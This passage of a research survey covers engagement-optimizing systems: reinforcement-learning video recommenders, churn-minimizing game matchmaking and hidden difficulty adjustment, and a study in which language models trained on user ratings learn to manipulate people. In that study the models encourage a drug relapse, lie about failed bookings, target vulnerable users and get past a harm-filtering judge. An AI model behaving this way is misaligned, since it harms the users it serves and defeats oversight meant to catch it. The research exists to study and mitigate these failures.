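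*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the YouTube system the cleanest public case of formal reinforcement learning inside a mature product, but notes that it was only one of many sources of candidate videos. A separate model decided which videos people saw. In a three-week test reported in 2019, YouTube engineers changed that second model to predict long-term engagement instead of immediate engagement, and people's sessions became longer.

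*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that used reinforcement learning to decide whether to send phone notifications. The system estimated the long-run reward from sending each notification and from dropping it, and sent it if sending was better by a large enough margin. It was rewarded for people's activity on Facebook and penalized for each notification it sent. A similar system for people who run Facebook pages learned from several weeks of data, so it could connect a notification with activity much later.

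Facebook's use of this notification system comes close to the experiment on reward timing that nobody seems to have published, because the system influenced when people heard from the app and engineers rewarded it for those people's activity. Facebook also adjusted the sending threshold to keep the proportion of notifications sent close to its earlier level, so the gain probably came from choosing which ones to send and when, rather than from sending more. Gauci and colleagues did not report whether the resulting timing was regular or irregular.

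Kuaishou's objective was more directly about bringing people back. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, trained a policy to minimize

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where T₁ is the time between the end of this visit and the start of the next, T₂ is the gap after that, and so on. With γ = 0.95, a gap 14 visits later still counts about half as much as the next one. The policy also earned reward for immediate watch time and interactions.

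At each request, the policy set the weights on eight predicted responses, such as watching for a long time, liking or commenting, and a formula then used those weights to rank the videos. Such a policy can favour a cliffhanger over a satisfying ending only if the two differ in their predicted responses. Cai and colleagues say that retention reflects satisfaction, but they report no survey that could test this.

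These three accounts are now out of date. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer YouTube system that ranks videos on the watch page, the home page and Shorts. The system calculates a video's value by comparing what happens after a click with what happens if the user leaves the page, since someone who leaves may come back anyway. Its main reward measures users' satisfaction with what they watch.

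*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, based on Google's Gemini models, that search YouTube's records for signals that predict engagement, write new reward functions and test them on live users. One successful change added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with the site. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the results, but the agent chooses the signals, so a harmful one could enter the reward without any person having thought of it. However, the agent has to explain why each proposal might help, which could give investigators a record of why it chose a signal.

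A recommender system that uses reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily optimize for return visits, and Kuaishou's newer systems differ in how far ahead they optimize. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes one that optimizes for the long-term relationship between a viewer and a creator. In the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), the reward depends on how long someone plays each video compared with other videos of similar length.

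| System | What it rewards | Horizon | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube candidates, 2018 | Activity after a click | 4–10 hours | Watch time +0.85% over an earlier RL version |
| Facebook notifications, 2018 | Activity, minus a penalty for each notification | Long-term, length not given | "Significant", with no figure |
| Kuaishou, 2023 | Shorter gaps between visits, plus immediate use | Many visits | App openings +0.45%, daily users +0.2% |
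| YouTube ranking, 2024 | Satisfaction with watches | Long-term, length not given | Satisfaction metric +0.21%, then +0.66% in a later test |
| Kuaishou viewer–creator system, 2024 | Value of the relationship | Long-term | Watch time +0.131%, weekly retention +0.021% |
| Kuaishou OneRec-V2, 2025 | Playing time | One video | Time in app +0.467% |

These gains are small partly because each system replaced one that was already good. With a 0.45% increase, someone who opens Kuaishou ten times a day would open it once more every 22 days. But the average would also rise by 0.45% if 1% of users, all with typical usage, opened the app 45% more often and nobody else changed, which would be much more worrying.

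Higher retention isn't a sign of planning. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports a test on Kwai, Kuaishou's app in Brazil, in which the number of users returning after a week rose by 0.19% when engineers added separate generators for watch time, sharing and new videos.

### Do people want what engagement ranking shows them?

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared Twitter's ranking with what its users said they wanted. In February 2023, 806 people installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

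The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 in both cases), and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17).

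Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's algorithm doesn't cater to what users say they want. Their evidence supports this for political tweets, but people slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The tweets were shown in random order, but nobody was assigned to use one feed or the other over time, so the audit shows what the ranking selected and how people reacted at the time, not the effects of months of use.

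A system doesn't need to plan ahead to do this. Twitter's ranking at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies, and people often reply out of anger.

Following people's stated wishes would not solve every problem. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked tweets by what each user said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry, but it also contained fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

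### Does ranking make people spend more time?

The evidence on how deployed recommender systems affect their users is stronger, because platforms have randomly assigned people to different feeds. Milli and colleagues report that in Twitter's internal tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed than with the chronological one.

An independent study found the same result on Meta's platforms. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms than those who kept the ranked feed.

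However, a chronological feed is a poor baseline for detecting compulsion. It shows a cousin's fifteenth holiday photo ahead of a close friend's wedding if the cousin posted later. People may leave it sooner simply because it is worse. The study's comparison with a ranked feed measures all the effects of ranking together, so it can't separate the extra time people enjoyed from time they would rather have spent elsewhere.

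Together, the Twitter findings give a rough version of the benefit test. Ranking increased the time people spent on Twitter, but people preferred the tweets it chose by only 0.06 standard deviations. That benefit looks small relative to the extra time, though the two results come from different people, and minutes and survey answers have no common scale. Even a small improvement in every tweet might be a good reason to stay longer.

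### Do feeds change what people think or want?

Guess and colleagues found that the chronological feed had no significant effect on political polarization, knowledge or other main attitudes, even though it showed people more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources, and showed Facebook users less uncivil language. This null result deserves considerable weight because the study was large, ran on the real platforms and lasted much longer than a laboratory session. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from people's feeds also had no detectable effect on their opinions.

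Research on YouTube's recommendations has been similarly reassuring about politics. As Milli and colleagues explain, studies found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that they were already looking for such material, contrary to the popular theory that YouTube led them down "rabbit holes" to it. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or politically slanted recommendations on a YouTube-like site. The slanted recommendations had little effect on their opinions about policy.

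An experiment on X's feed produced stronger results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. Seeing fewer posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes made people warmer towards the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. Because the researchers chose whether people saw more or fewer of these posts, the experiment showed that a feed can alter these feelings, but not that X's own system had learned to do so.

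*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active US users to X's own ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. One likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the ranking was turned off.

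Because of this asymmetry, the Meta study is good evidence that turning off ranking changes little over a few months, but weaker evidence about what years of ranking had done. Most people in the study had used ranked feeds for years. If the feeds had already influenced their opinions or whom they followed, three months without ranking might not undo that.

Short experiments can also miss changes that build up slowly. With 5,000 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.056 standard deviations. It would usually miss a change of 0.02 standard deviations over three months. If opinions kept moving at that rate for five years, they would shift by 0.4, more than most of the effects in Milli and colleagues' audit. There is no evidence that opinions keep drifting this way, but a three-month null result can't rule it out.

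Political opinion is also an odd measure of compulsion, since making a user more conservative serves an engagement-maximizing system's objective only if that user clicks more. Changes in taste are more directly relevant, and laboratory studies show that recommendations can influence what people say they like. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), participants saw artificially high or low predicted ratings for a television show or a joke, and their own ratings shifted towards the number they had seen.

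If a system trained on those ratings, they would confirm its predictions, much as the news site's readers became easier to predict. But the participants may only have changed how they used the rating scale. As in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, the researchers introduced the manipulation themselves.

### Why none of this isolates a learned tactic

Outsiders rarely know enough about a system to attribute a change in its users to a learned tactic. In PPC Land's *subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed youtube director says*, a YouTube director says that the importance of each signal varies between people and, for the same person, over time. Two viewers with identical histories might therefore see different videos because of a tactic, an ordinary prediction or chance.

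Creators adapt to the ranking too. Suppose a platform starts giving more weight to replies. Commentators notice that their angriest posts now reach more people, so they write more of them. The feed becomes angrier even if the ranking software never changes again. Someone comparing the feed before and after would easily mistake what the creators learned for something the software learned.

Comparing ranked and chronological feeds at the same moment reduces this problem, because both draw on posts that creators have already adapted. But the comparison misses part of the ranking's influence. If every creator has learned to write angrily, both feeds will show angry posts. Milli and colleagues add that people often follow accounts they first found through the ranked feed, so even the chronological feed reflects earlier recommendations. Guess and colleagues' experiment has the same limit, since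 changing the feeds of a few thousand people doesn't change what everyone else posts.

Better matching can also look the same as compulsion in usage records. If a woman discovers pottery videos and starts visiting twice a day, her watch time, return visits and tastes all change, as they would if the system had made her a compulsive user.

### An experiment that would isolate one

A platform could separate these explanations by training several recommenders that differ only in their reward or horizon. YouTube already has much of the machinery. Wu and colleagues train each experimental ranking model on a small slice of traffic, such as 1%, so that it learns from the users it serves. With users' consent, a company could randomly assign them to three groups:

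| Group | Reward | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | Engagement | Several weeks |
| B | Engagement | Next video only |
| C | Users' later judgement of the time they spent | Several weeks |

All three would use the same algorithm and the same stock of videos. Creators would have little reason to adapt to such small groups, and any adaptation would affect all three. Comparing A with B would show what planning ahead adds, and comparing A with C would show whether the engagement metric was responsible.

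Some users in group A would then receive the same videos in a random order. The system should keep most of its advantage if it has only become better at finding videos they like, but lose much of it if it depends on a tactic such as ending each visit on an unresolved question. A harmless system may also depend on order, for example to space out songs and prevent boredom, so the researchers would need to measure benefit separately. They could use Carroll and colleagues' advance question about planned time, and a later one about whether people were glad of the time they had spent. Moving everyone to the same recommender at the end would show whether group A's tastes had changed lastingly.

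Detecting a 0.5% difference in watch time would take about 640,000 people per group, by Kohavi and colleagues' rule of thumb, if the standard deviation of watch time equals its mean. Most academics could not run a test that large, but Kuaishou put over 20 million people in the treatment group of one test of its viewer–creator system. Suppose group A returned more often than the others, exceeded their own planned time and were no happier about it, and that shuffling the videos removed the difference. Engineers could then search the logs for the sequence responsible and check whether anyone had designed it.

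## Do game matchmaking and difficulty systems learn to arrange wins and losses?

A learning system in a competitive online game has fewer ways to influence people than a video recommender does. It chooses an opponent or a difficulty level, the player wins or loses, and the company records whether they play again. This makes it easier to trace patterns in players' experiences back to the metric that produced them.

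Matchmaking software decides who plays whom. It usually estimates each player's skill from past results and pairs people of similar skill, on the theory that players prefer close matches. In *EOMM*, Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) questioned that theory using data from Electronic Arts, publisher of the FIFA football games. They proposed engagement-optimized matchmaking (EOMM), which pairs players so that as few as possible stop playing.

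### Pairing players to reduce churn

Churn means ceasing to use a product. Game companies usually count a player as having churned after a set period without a match. In one popular EA game, the share of players who stopped for at least a week after a match varied with their last three results. In this table W is a win, L a loss and D a draw, with the latest result last:

| Last three results | Churn risk |
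|---|---|
| DLW, LLW, LDW, DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL, LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

A player who had just won after two losses was less likely to leave than one who had won three times running.

Chen and colleagues assume that an opponent affects a player's churn only through the result of the match. The cost of pairing player i with player j is then

cost(i, j) = Σ P(o) × [churnᵢ(o) + churnⱼ(o)]

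where the sum covers every possible result o. A skill model supplies P(o), the probability of that result. A second model, trained on past players, supplies each player's churn risk after it, given their recent history. The program then solves a problem called minimum-weight perfect matching: it puts every waiting player into exactly one pair so that the total cost is as low as possible.

Suppose Ana and Ben are strong players who have each just lost twice, while Cal and Dee are weak players who have each just won twice. A strong player beats a weak one 90% of the time, equals win half the time, and nobody draws. Using the churn figures above, with 2.7% for LLW, the costs in percentage points are:

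| Match | Expected churn of the two players |
|---|---|
| Ana v Ben | 2.7 + 5.1 = 7.8 |
| Cal v Dee | 3.7 + 4.9 = 8.6 |
| Any strong player v any weak one | 0.9 × (2.7 + 4.9) + 0.1 × (5.1 + 3.7) = 7.72 |

The four players' churn risks add up to 16.4 percentage points in two fair matches and 15.44 in two lopsided ones, so the program chooses the lopsided ones. In 1,000 such groups of four, about 154 players would leave instead of 164. Fewer players leave after lopsided matches because winning instead of losing cuts churn by 2.4 points for someone who has lost twice, but by only 1.2 points for someone who has won twice. Each match has only one winner, so the program picks pairings that favor the player whose churn a win would reduce most.

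If the strong players had won twice and the weak ones had lost twice, the lopsided matches would score worse (17.36) than the fair ones, and the program would choose the fair ones. So the same objective can produce fair or lopsided matches, depending on whether the strong or the weak players have been losing.

### How it compared with fair and random matching

Chen and colleagues prove that matching by skill is the best policy when two conditions hold. A player's risk of leaving must depend only on the result of the next match, and two players who draw must have a lower combined risk than a winner and a loser. If a draw instead carries the higher combined risk, matching by skill is the worst possible policy. Both results assume that evenly matched players draw more often, but in the EA data about 20% of matches ended in draws whatever the skill gap. If churn depended only on the next result,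 every pairing in this game would therefore have the same expected churn, so any advantage for EOMM has to come from differences in players' histories.

To look for an advantage, the researchers fitted their models to 36.9 million one-against-one matches among 1.68 million players. They then simulated pools of waiting players, drew the results and departures from the fitted models, and counted how many would play again within eight hours. The table gives averages over 10,000 rounds:

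| Players in pool | Random | Skill-based | EOMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.81 | 52.52 | 51.90 |
| 200 | 103.97 | 103.96 | 104.24 |
| 300 | 156.09 | 156.05 | 157.50 |
| 400 | 207.09 | 207.43 | 209.37 |
| 500 | 259.65 | 259.24 | 261.19 |

EOMM retained 0.3% to 0.9% more players than skill-based matching in the four larger pools, but 1.2% fewer in the smallest. Chen and colleagues suggest that randomness explains the exception, but the gap is 0.62 players, and chance should move an average over 10,000 rounds of 100 players by only about 0.05. The exception is also odd because the simulated players left according to the same model that EOMM used to minimize departures, so no other method should retain more players on average. Perhaps the simulated pools differed in some other way, which would also make the gains in the larger pools less certain.

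The researchers calculate that an average advantage of 0.7% per match would compound to 15% over 20 matches. But about half of the remaining simulated players stopped after each match, so only about two in a million would play all 20.

This is a simulation, so no real player received a match that EOMM chose. It also assumes that people would respond to arranged results as past players responded to ordinary ones.

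### Difficulty that maximizes rounds played

Dynamic difficulty adjustment makes a game easier or harder during play. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) describes an EA system deployed in live games. Its main example is a mobile puzzle game with more than 200 levels, in which players swap coloured pieces to line up three of a kind.

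The system represents a player's progress as a graph. Each point is a level and an attempt, such as the third try at level 40. A win leads to the first attempt at the next level, a loss leads to another attempt at the same level, and after either the player may quit for good. If R(k, t) is the number of rounds the system expects from a player starting attempt t at level k, then

R(k, t) = 1 + w(1 − c_W) R(k+1, 1) + (1 − w)(1 − c_L) R(k, t+1)

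where w is the probability of winning, c_W is the probability of quitting after a win and c_L is the probability of quitting after a loss. Xue and colleagues estimated the quitting rates from past players. They then worked backwards from the end of the game, where R is zero, and chose the w at each point that gives the most rounds.

R, the expected number of further rounds, changes linearly with w, the chance of winning, so the best choice is always the easiest or the hardest setting allowed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of players quit after a win and the rest play 50 more rounds, for an average of 49.5. After a loss on the first attempt, 1% also quit, but the rest play 51 more rounds because they still have this level to beat. The average after a loss is then about 50.5, so the system picks the hardest setting. By the tenth attempt, 6% quit after a loss and the rest play 50 more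 rounds. The average after a loss is now only 47, so the system picks the easiest setting. The player would struggle for a while and then suddenly find the level easy, though nobody had planned that sequence.

Under this formula, the system always selects the hardest setting on the final level, up to the limit of 30 attempts that the engineers imposed, because winning there leads to no more rounds.

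The system changed the difficulty by choosing among 100 starting arrangements of the pieces. On one level, players won 75% of the time with the easiest arrangement and 15% with the hardest. Xue and colleagues wanted a method players couldn't see, because noticing the help would spoil their sense of accomplishment.

In A/B tests lasting several months, players with the system played 4.4% to 7.9% more rounds than players with random arrangements, and spent 4.4% to 9.0% more time on the game. Their in-game spending did not differ significantly. Unlike the EOMM results, these gains were measured in real players. But Xue and colleagues don't report how often the system chose hard arrangements, and they did not measure enjoyment. Much of the gain could have come from easing levels that were already too hard. When the system kept recommending an easier setting for a level, EA's designers made that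 level easier for everybody.

### Learning to build teams

Optimizing matches is fairly easy for pairs of players but not for teams. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024), a technical account of matchmaking in the shooting game Call of Duty, notes that 300 waiting players could form more than 8 × 10²⁰ different groups of 12. Researchers have therefore used neural networks that learn to pick good teams without checking every combination. GloMatch, a 2021 system, used reinforcement learning to build teams one player at a time.

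*EnMatch* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a matchmaking system at the Chinese company NetEase. One network predicts how likely each player is to start another match within 30 minutes. A second network chooses whole teams and is trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the total of those predictions across all the matches it makes from a pool of players. It can therefore accept a worse match now if that leaves better players for the next one. Engineers ruled out matches with very large skill gaps.

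NetEase tested several matchmakers for two weeks in a basketball game and an online role-playing game, giving each the same share of traffic. Two of the older algorithms ran in both a fair version and an engagement version:

| Matchmaker | Goal | Basketball matches | Role-playing matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptMatch | Fairness | 197,862 | 50,637 |
| OptMatch | Engagement | 219,284 | 54,924 |
| GloMatch | Fairness | 195,993 | 50,795 |
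| GloMatch | Engagement | 214,973 | 55,133 |
| EnMatch | Engagement | 222,880 | 59,097 |

Changing the goal of the same algorithm increased the number of matches by 8% to 11%. This is unusually direct evidence from deployed products that optimizing for the metric causes extra play, but it meets only half of the selection test, because Wang and colleagues don't report what sequences of wins and losses the engagement versions produced. Those versions may have kept people playing by arranging results or by grouping teammates who got on well. In a separate comparison, teams that mixed one skilled player with two weaker ones chatted more and gave each other more upvotes than teams of equals, whether they won or lost.

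EOMM plans only for the next match, but *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games*, by Chen, Elmachtoub and Lei, models a matchmaker that plans further ahead. In the simplest case, players have one of two skill levels and leave only after a losing streak. The best policy then takes into account how current matches will change the future mix of strong and weak players. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) reports that the researchers used 5.4 million matches from the chess site Lichess to compare this policy with skill-based matching. Their model predicted 4% to 6% more engagement, but Lichess did not try the policy on its players.

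Their model also includes bots, which are computer-controlled opponents. A matchmaker's main constraint is that one person's win requires another person to lose. Bots remove that constraint, because a company can let anyone beat a bot.

*Level Up* uses a statistical model to estimate each player's current engagement from their behaviour, then matches players according to that estimate. *Engagement-Oriented Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* (2025) considers churn when adjusting difficulty, and says that traditional methods give churn little weight.

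### How much did the designers intend?

The 2017 method has no rule for helping players on a losing streak, although PCGamesN describes engagement-optimized matchmaking as a system that gives them better teammates and worse opponents so that a big win will keep them playing. Ana and Ben got easy opponents because of the churn figures. If losing had upset players on winning streaks the most, those figures would have been different, and the same program would have protected winning streaks.

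In NetEase's data, among players who had taken a leading role in three matches running, churn was 8.4% after three losses and 4.9% after three wins. Among those who had played a supporting role each time, it was 6.2% and 5.9%. A system fitted to these figures might do more to end losing streaks for leading players than for supporting ones, even if no designer had thought of treating them differently.

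The designers of these systems still intended more than the engineers of a video recommender usually do. Chen and colleagues chose churn as the metric, knew that match results affected it, and let their system reduce it only through those results. They left the data to determine who should win when. Xue and colleagues likewise chose to count rounds partly to stop the system from rushing players to the end of the game. So the general practice of arranging results to retain players was designed, though the particular sequence of wins and losses may not have been.

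### What companies are known to have used

The best evidence of commercial use comes from game companies' own researchers. Xue and colleagues report that EA used their difficulty system in multiple games, and Wang and colleagues report live tests in two NetEase games.

Patents are weaker evidence, because companies often patent ideas they never use. EA holds patents on both of its methods. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323* describes the difficulty patent, which covers adjusting difficulty by choosing a game's starting arrangement. Patent Arcade's *U.S. Pat. No. 10,751,629* reproduces the matchmaking patent, which lists higher in-game spending as an alternative goal.

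An Activision patent filed in 2015 proposes matching a novice with an expert so that the novice will want to buy the expert's weapon, according to GameSpot's *Activision Clarifies Its Patent For Encouraging Microtransactions*. Because a person wrote down the tactic and its intended effect, it would not count as discovered without design intent, even if a learning system carried it out. Activision said that the patent was exploratory and that no game had used it.

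Players have also accused companies of rigging matches. A class action of November 2020 alleged that EA secretly weakened the footballers on players' teams so that players would buy loot boxes, which are paid packs with random contents. The plaintiffs dropped the case after EA gave them technical information and access to its engineers, according to PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers*. EA says in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that the technology has never been in its FIFA, Madden or NHL games, and that it would not use it to give anyone an advantage in online multiplayer. The plaintiffs' withdrawal makes that denial more credible, but it covers only difficulty, not how EA chooses opponents.

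NetEase has denied using EOMM in its shooter Marvel Rivals, as PCGamesN (2025) reports. Its tests in two other games don't contradict this.

Losing streaks are poor evidence of rigging. Activision points out that about 3% of players will lose five even matches in a row. Over 100 such matches, a player has about an 80% chance of at least one streak that long.

Activision has also published experiments on its matchmaking. Call of Duty's matchmaker follows human-written rules that prioritize a good connection and a short wait over skill. Staff adjust the settings through A/B tests, which they judge by how long people keep playing, how often they quit matches, match results and surveys. Any selection for retention therefore comes mainly from these tests.

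In early 2024, Activision loosened the skill rules in matchmaking for half of its North American players of Modern Warfare III. After a month, fewer players were returning within 14 days in every skill group except the top 10%, and quitting during matches rose for 80% of players. When Activision tightened the rules instead, quitting fell for 90% of players, but the most skilled had a worse time, and Activision kept the existing balance. These results come from Activision, which was defending a practice many players disliked. It acknowledges that the effect on returns may look small but expects it to compound.

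The company later went against its own findings. Call of Duty (2024) had predicted that weaker players would avoid a playlist that ignored skill. But GamesRadar+'s *Activision finally gives in and confirms Call of Duty Black Ops 7* (2025) reports that Black Ops 7 would match players with minimal regard to skill by default, after players praised this approach in a trial. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025) adds that skill would be an important factor in only one playlist at launch. Evidently, people can overrule a setting that retention tests favour if enough players complain.

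### Are players just getting the matches they want?

A defender of these systems could reply that people return to games because they enjoy a close match or a well-judged challenge. *Exploring Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Videogames* (Sepulveda, Besoain and Barriga, 2020) states the usual view that games are most entertaining when their difficulty suits the player's skill. Unpredictability can also be part of the fun. *DL-DDA* (2021) describes an earlier method that treats a chase game as most interesting when some rounds are short and others long.

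In Activision's experiments, mixing skill levels more widely produced more one-sided matches and made players in most skill groups somewhat less likely to return. The company's surveys also link both one-sided matches and quitting to less fun. If that holds elsewhere, a system that minimizes churn would often choose fair matches anyway.

EA's churn figures only partly support the idea that people like close games. Players who had just drawn three matches in a row were among the least likely to quit, and those with three straight wins were more likely to quit than those who had won after two losses. Yet in the simulation, fair matching retained no more players than random matching in most pools. This is weak evidence against the idea, because the churn model recorded the coming match only as a win, loss or draw. A narrow defeat and a rout had the same effect on whether a simulated player left,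 so the simulation could not have shown a preference for close matches.

*Match experiences affect interest* analysed about six million matches in the game Everybody's Marble. Weaker opponents reduced churn more than evenly matched ones did, although frequent wins increased it. If this finding holds, the fairest matches are not always the best at retaining players, and a system that learns from churn could learn to arrange less fair ones.

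Such departures could still be good for players. Someone who has lost twice may be delighted to win easily, and the loser may barely mind. But the value of an arranged win may depend on the player not knowing about it, as Xue and colleagues recognized when they hid their difficulty control. Someone who finally beats a level on the tenth attempt may feel proud of having improved, even though the game supplied an easier board. That player might enjoy the win but object to the arrangement after learning of it, and churn data can't measure either reaction. NetEase has already run fair and engagement versions of the same algorithm side by side. To learn about both reactions, it could ask players in each group how much they enjoyed their matches, then tell them how the system had chosen their opponents and ask again.

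## Do language models trained on user feedback learn to manipulate users in experiments?

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a game's matchmaking system, which can only choose players' opponents. Training on user feedback adjusts a language model to raise its users' ratings or other signals, such as thumbs up. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this training would teach a well-behaved chatbot to manipulate people. The chatbot learned to manipulate simulated users within a few rounds of training.

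### Training on thumbs up

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. In each round, it held thousands of conversations with simulated users. Another language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization to make replies like those in the best conversations more likely and those in the worst less likely, and began the next round with the updated model. This method suits real products because it doesn't need users to compare two answers to the same question.

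The conversations began from about 128,000 situations, all written by a language model:

| Setting | Openings | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage the wish |
| Booking help | 12,800 | No mention of a failed booking | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on risky actions | 25,600 | A good mood after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers |
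| Political questions | 12,800 | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

In one therapy conversation, a chef recovering from a heroin overdose asked about taking "just a small hit" before a critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. In the booking setting, the software always failed and the user couldn't see the error message, so the model could earn a good rating at the time by lying.

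In the advice setting, a simulated transplant patient wondered whether to skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The model suggested taking a break. The patient skipped the dose and felt wonderful, and the model's later replies got better ratings. The model had learned to influence what the user did because of how the user would feel afterwards.

Before training, the model was almost entirely harmless, apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree with people about politics. Within a few rounds of training, it began to give harmful replies, which then became more extreme. On the most dangerous therapy topics, it came to give harmful replies 100% of the time to users who rewarded them. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

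These results come close to passing the selection test. The starting model rarely gave such replies, so imitation of its original training text can't explain the change. The result on the design test is less clear, because the researchers picked settings where they expected trouble and simulated users who rewarded it, but nobody told the model to talk people out of their bookings.

### Learning whom to manipulate

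In the first therapy runs, every user rewarded encouragement. Many real people would prefer a hard truth, so Williams and colleagues mixed in users who gave higher ratings to responsible advice. The model could read notes on each user's background and personality. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to give them harmful replies while behaving normally with everyone else.

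For example, a restaurant owner called Mateo admits to shouting at his staff and his wife. The trained model helps him look for the causes of his anger if the notes describe him as open to feedback, but if they describe him as believing the chatbot is infallible, it blames his staff and family and tells him to yell more.

Some simple arithmetic shows why this pays. Suppose that, compared with a safe reply, a harmful one gains 1 point from a vulnerable user and loses 0.5 from anyone else. The average change per conversation is then:

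- Harmful replies to everyone: 0.02 × 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.47
- Harmful replies to vulnerable users only: 0.02 × 1 = +0.02

A model gets the most reward by targeting vulnerable users if it can tell them apart from the others, and by being safe with everyone if it can't. With these rewards, targeting does worse than being safe with everyone if the model mistakes more than about 4% of the other users for vulnerable ones.

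Williams and colleagues also ran a version in which half the users were vulnerable and everyone opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell the two groups apart by their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others. Under the payoffs above, such a model gains an average of 0.325 per conversation when half of users are vulnerable but loses 0.083 when 2% are. Rarity therefore protects vulnerable users only if the model also has difficulty recognizing them.

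The model can also learn to target vulnerable users by a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In another version of the experiment, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first.

The way developers select examples could give a small minority of users a large influence. If a developer pools all conversations and keeps the best-rated 6.25%, vulnerable users who make up 2% of the total could supply almost a third of the positive examples. In a blog post also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers add that the number of examples probably matters more than the percentage, since a model can learn about Paris even if Paris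 takes up less than 5% of its training text.

### Two attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when those examples made up 75% of the data.

The researchers then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried several versions of this filter, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably.

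Using a judge to filter harmful conversations out of the training data failed in therapy talk and political questions. The judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce them. The researchers attribute this to the model extrapolating from borderline cases. Suppose replies with harm levels 0, 1 and 2 earn ratings of 5, 6 and 7, and the judge removes anything above 2. The remaining examples still favour more harm, so each round of training moves the model further in that direction. By the end of the therapy runs, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. It could still have protected users in these settings by blocking replies before they were sent.

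In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model began talking users out of booking instead. When a user who wanted a film festival pass worried about reading subtitles, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a trailer first. The judge often missed this tactic, although it could see the failed booking and had instructions to treat hiding an error as deception. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the research, Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole, because the ratings still reward any manipulation the judge misses.

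### Why standard tests missed the change

The researchers gave the trained models three standard tests. Two measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. One checks whether a user's hints change the model's answers to quiz questions, and the other checks whether a user's opinion of a piece of work changes the model's feedback on it. The third test measures toxicity by how often at least one of a model's 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse.

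| Model | Sycophancy (answers) | Sycophancy (feedback) | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
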